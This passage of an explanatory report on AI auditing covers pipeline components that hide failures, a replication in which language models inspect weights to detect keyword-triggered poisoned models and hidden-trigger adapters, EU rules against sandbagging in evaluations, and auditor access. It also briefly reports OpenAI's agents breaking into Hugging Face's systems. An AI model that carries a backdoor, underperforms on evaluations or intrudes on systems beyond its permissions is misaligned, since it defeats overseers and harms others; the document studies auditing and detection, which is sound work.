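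*Caught in the Cascade*, a 2025 workshop paper by Neumann and Singh, introduced the example of a workplace mental-health chatbot. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed", and a database adds her recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside company's classifier labels the combined text a mental-health crisis, and the language model receives a crisis plan to work from. Her passing complaint ends up as a formal report to her employer. This response might be appropriate, but an auditor who gave the same sentence to the language model alone would never see it. An auditor who tested the finished chatbot would see the escalation but wouldn't know which component caused it.

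A filter can make a product's failure rate much lower than that of the model behind it. In a hypothetical audit, a model gives a harmful answer to 2% of the auditor's prompts and a filter catches 95% of those answers, so the product fails on 0.1%. In 1,000 prompts, the auditor should expect about 20 harmful answers from the model but only one from the product, with a 37% chance of seeing none from the product. Both results are correct, and the product's rate is the one that matters to its users, but any other company that licenses the model without the filter needs to know the model's rate.

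A system prompt or a stored memory can also introduce a fault that the bare model doesn't have. A finding about the product can go out of date even when the model stays the same, because someone may have changed the system prompt or the filter. Agents make this worse because they choose their tools as they work, so two runs of the same test may use different software.

The software around a model can remain hidden even when the model's weights are open. Usually nobody can see the whole chain, because each company controls and observes only its own part. An auditor therefore needs the current system prompt, the version of each component, and logs of what each one received and passed on. Ideally, she would also run the same prompts with the filters on and off. Neumann and Singh warn that publishing safety-related prompts could help attackers, so they suggest disclosing them selectively. They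 support their case with a literature review and hypothetical examples, and did not measure how often audits go wrong because of hidden components.

### Language models that read weights

An auditor who gets the weights still has to interpret them. In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a frontier language model from OpenAI, could identify what small networks had each learned to do from their raw weights. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated the work in a three-day sprint at the Alan Turing Institute and extended it to auditing (*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, 2026).

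The basic result held up. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the right video game for all the game-playing networks they were given, and their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. But much of the information that identifies the game was in the first layer, where each weight belongs to a known square of the game board, and a person can see the same pattern in a simple heat map. On three games the researchers trained themselves, Astra recovered the layout but mostly missed the rules. For example, it found the nine holes in Whac-A-Mole but wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them.

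For the audit test, Goworek and colleagues trained small language models with 190 million parameters. They poisoned some of them by adding training examples that make a model write gibberish whenever it sees one keyword. Astra received one clean and one poisoned model as plain text and had to say which was which. It could read files but not run code. The researchers also tried pairs of adapters. The last column assumes that the runs were independent.

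| What Astra had to pick out | Correct | Chance of doing as well by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Adapter with a malicious persona | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| Adapter with a hidden trigger | 30 of 64 | 73% |

Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, picked out the first poisoned model in 23 of 28 completed runs, but neither it nor Astra found the keyword or described what the poisoned models did. Even when Astra chose correctly, its reasons were wrong. In the model poisoned throughout training, a few rare tokens had trained values, while in the clean model they looked untouched, and Astra took these tokens for the trigger. The trained values were more likely a by-product of the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn from the whole vocabulary. With the model poisoned afterwards,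 Astra mostly concluded that the training had taught the model to stop writing early.

Astra's ten correct answers show only that it can reliably spot one unusual model, because every run used the same poisoned model and Astra gave the same evidence each time. That model should also have been easy to spot, because the researchers trained it separately from the start. The model poisoned afterwards was the clean model with a little extra training, which is closer to what an auditor would face if someone tampered with a finished model.

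A finding like this could justify examining one of two models first, if the auditor already has good reason to suspect that one is poisoned. It could not justify rejecting a model, because Astra worked from the premise that one model in each pair was bad and was never given two clean ones, so nobody knows how often it would flag a harmless model. A model trained on unusual but innocent text might show the same marks on rare tokens. The finding also could not justify clearing a model, given the results on hidden triggers.

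Scale is another obstacle, since a model with 70 billion parameters has nearly 370 times as many weights as these models. The study also needs checking, since Opus 5.5 and Astra wrote most of its code and no one has independently reviewed it.

### What the EU's code asks for

The European Union has turned some of these ideas into commitments. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers models with "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act, and the Commission says it is relevant to only a small number of providers. The code is voluntary, and providers may show that they comply with the Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules, including by requesting access to models.

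Companies that sign the code agree to carry out a full risk assessment, including model evaluations, before they put a model on the market. During development, they may run lighter tests that don't have to meet the standards in the code's Appendix 3.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises those standards, which require much more than asking a list of questions. Signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises both under-elicitation and deception by the model. Their methods, which can include fine-tuning, tools and prompt engineering, must match the abilities of likely misusers and the way people will use the model. A developer that tried one wording of each question and reported the score would struggle to meet this standard. Training the model on demonstrations, as in AISI's sandbagging game, would come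 closer.

According to an encyclopedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Appendix 3.5 also requires independent external evaluators. A signatory is exempt if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Similar benchmark performance is part of the test for the second exemption. This criterion is awkward because benchmark scores come from prompt-based tests, so a model with a hidden ability would look more similar to a safe one than it is.

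The code also covers some of what lies between the user and the model. Under its recitals, signatories should consider the wider system's architecture and the other software that may include the model, as far as they can foresee these. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* notes that Measure 7.1 covers the system prompts for all of a signatory's own AI systems. In the mental-health example, however, other companies ran the database and the classifier, so the model developer's system prompts would not explain the escalation.

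### Developers' objections and the proposed replies

Developers worry most about leaks. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without safeguards, and a competitor could learn a lot from its training methods. Training data can also contain personal information. Charnock and colleagues accept that even partial internal access may reveal details of a model's architecture. They also count the developer's limited capacity as a drawback, since outside evaluators need support from its staff. But refusing internal access doesn't remove the risk of leaks. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders have used ordinary query access to extract training data and to train imitations of a model.

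Casper and colleagues suggest giving auditors what they call de facto white-box access, in which the weights stay on the developer's servers and auditors send their analyses there to run. Alternatively, auditors could develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, and the developer would then run them on the real ones. The interface would need careful design, because some combinations of harmless-looking results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for settling disputes when a developer objects to a particular request.

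Auditors could also work on the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites, and financial auditors routinely see confidential accounts under rules on secrecy and conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues think similar rules could make an AI auditor no more likely to leak than an employee. Employees may be the greater risk, because companies regularly recruit researchers from their competitors.

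Auditors working at a developer's offices may still lack the access they need. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, they were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. An auditor negotiating such a visit would need to settle which models she can run, which records she can read and who decides what she may publish.

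If a developer still refuses internal access, Goyal and colleagues suggest asking for more data or computing power instead. That could be worth accepting for a fairness audit, where thousands of extra queries would probably help more than access to the hidden layers. An auditor testing whether a model lies would do better to keep asking for access to a single hidden layer.
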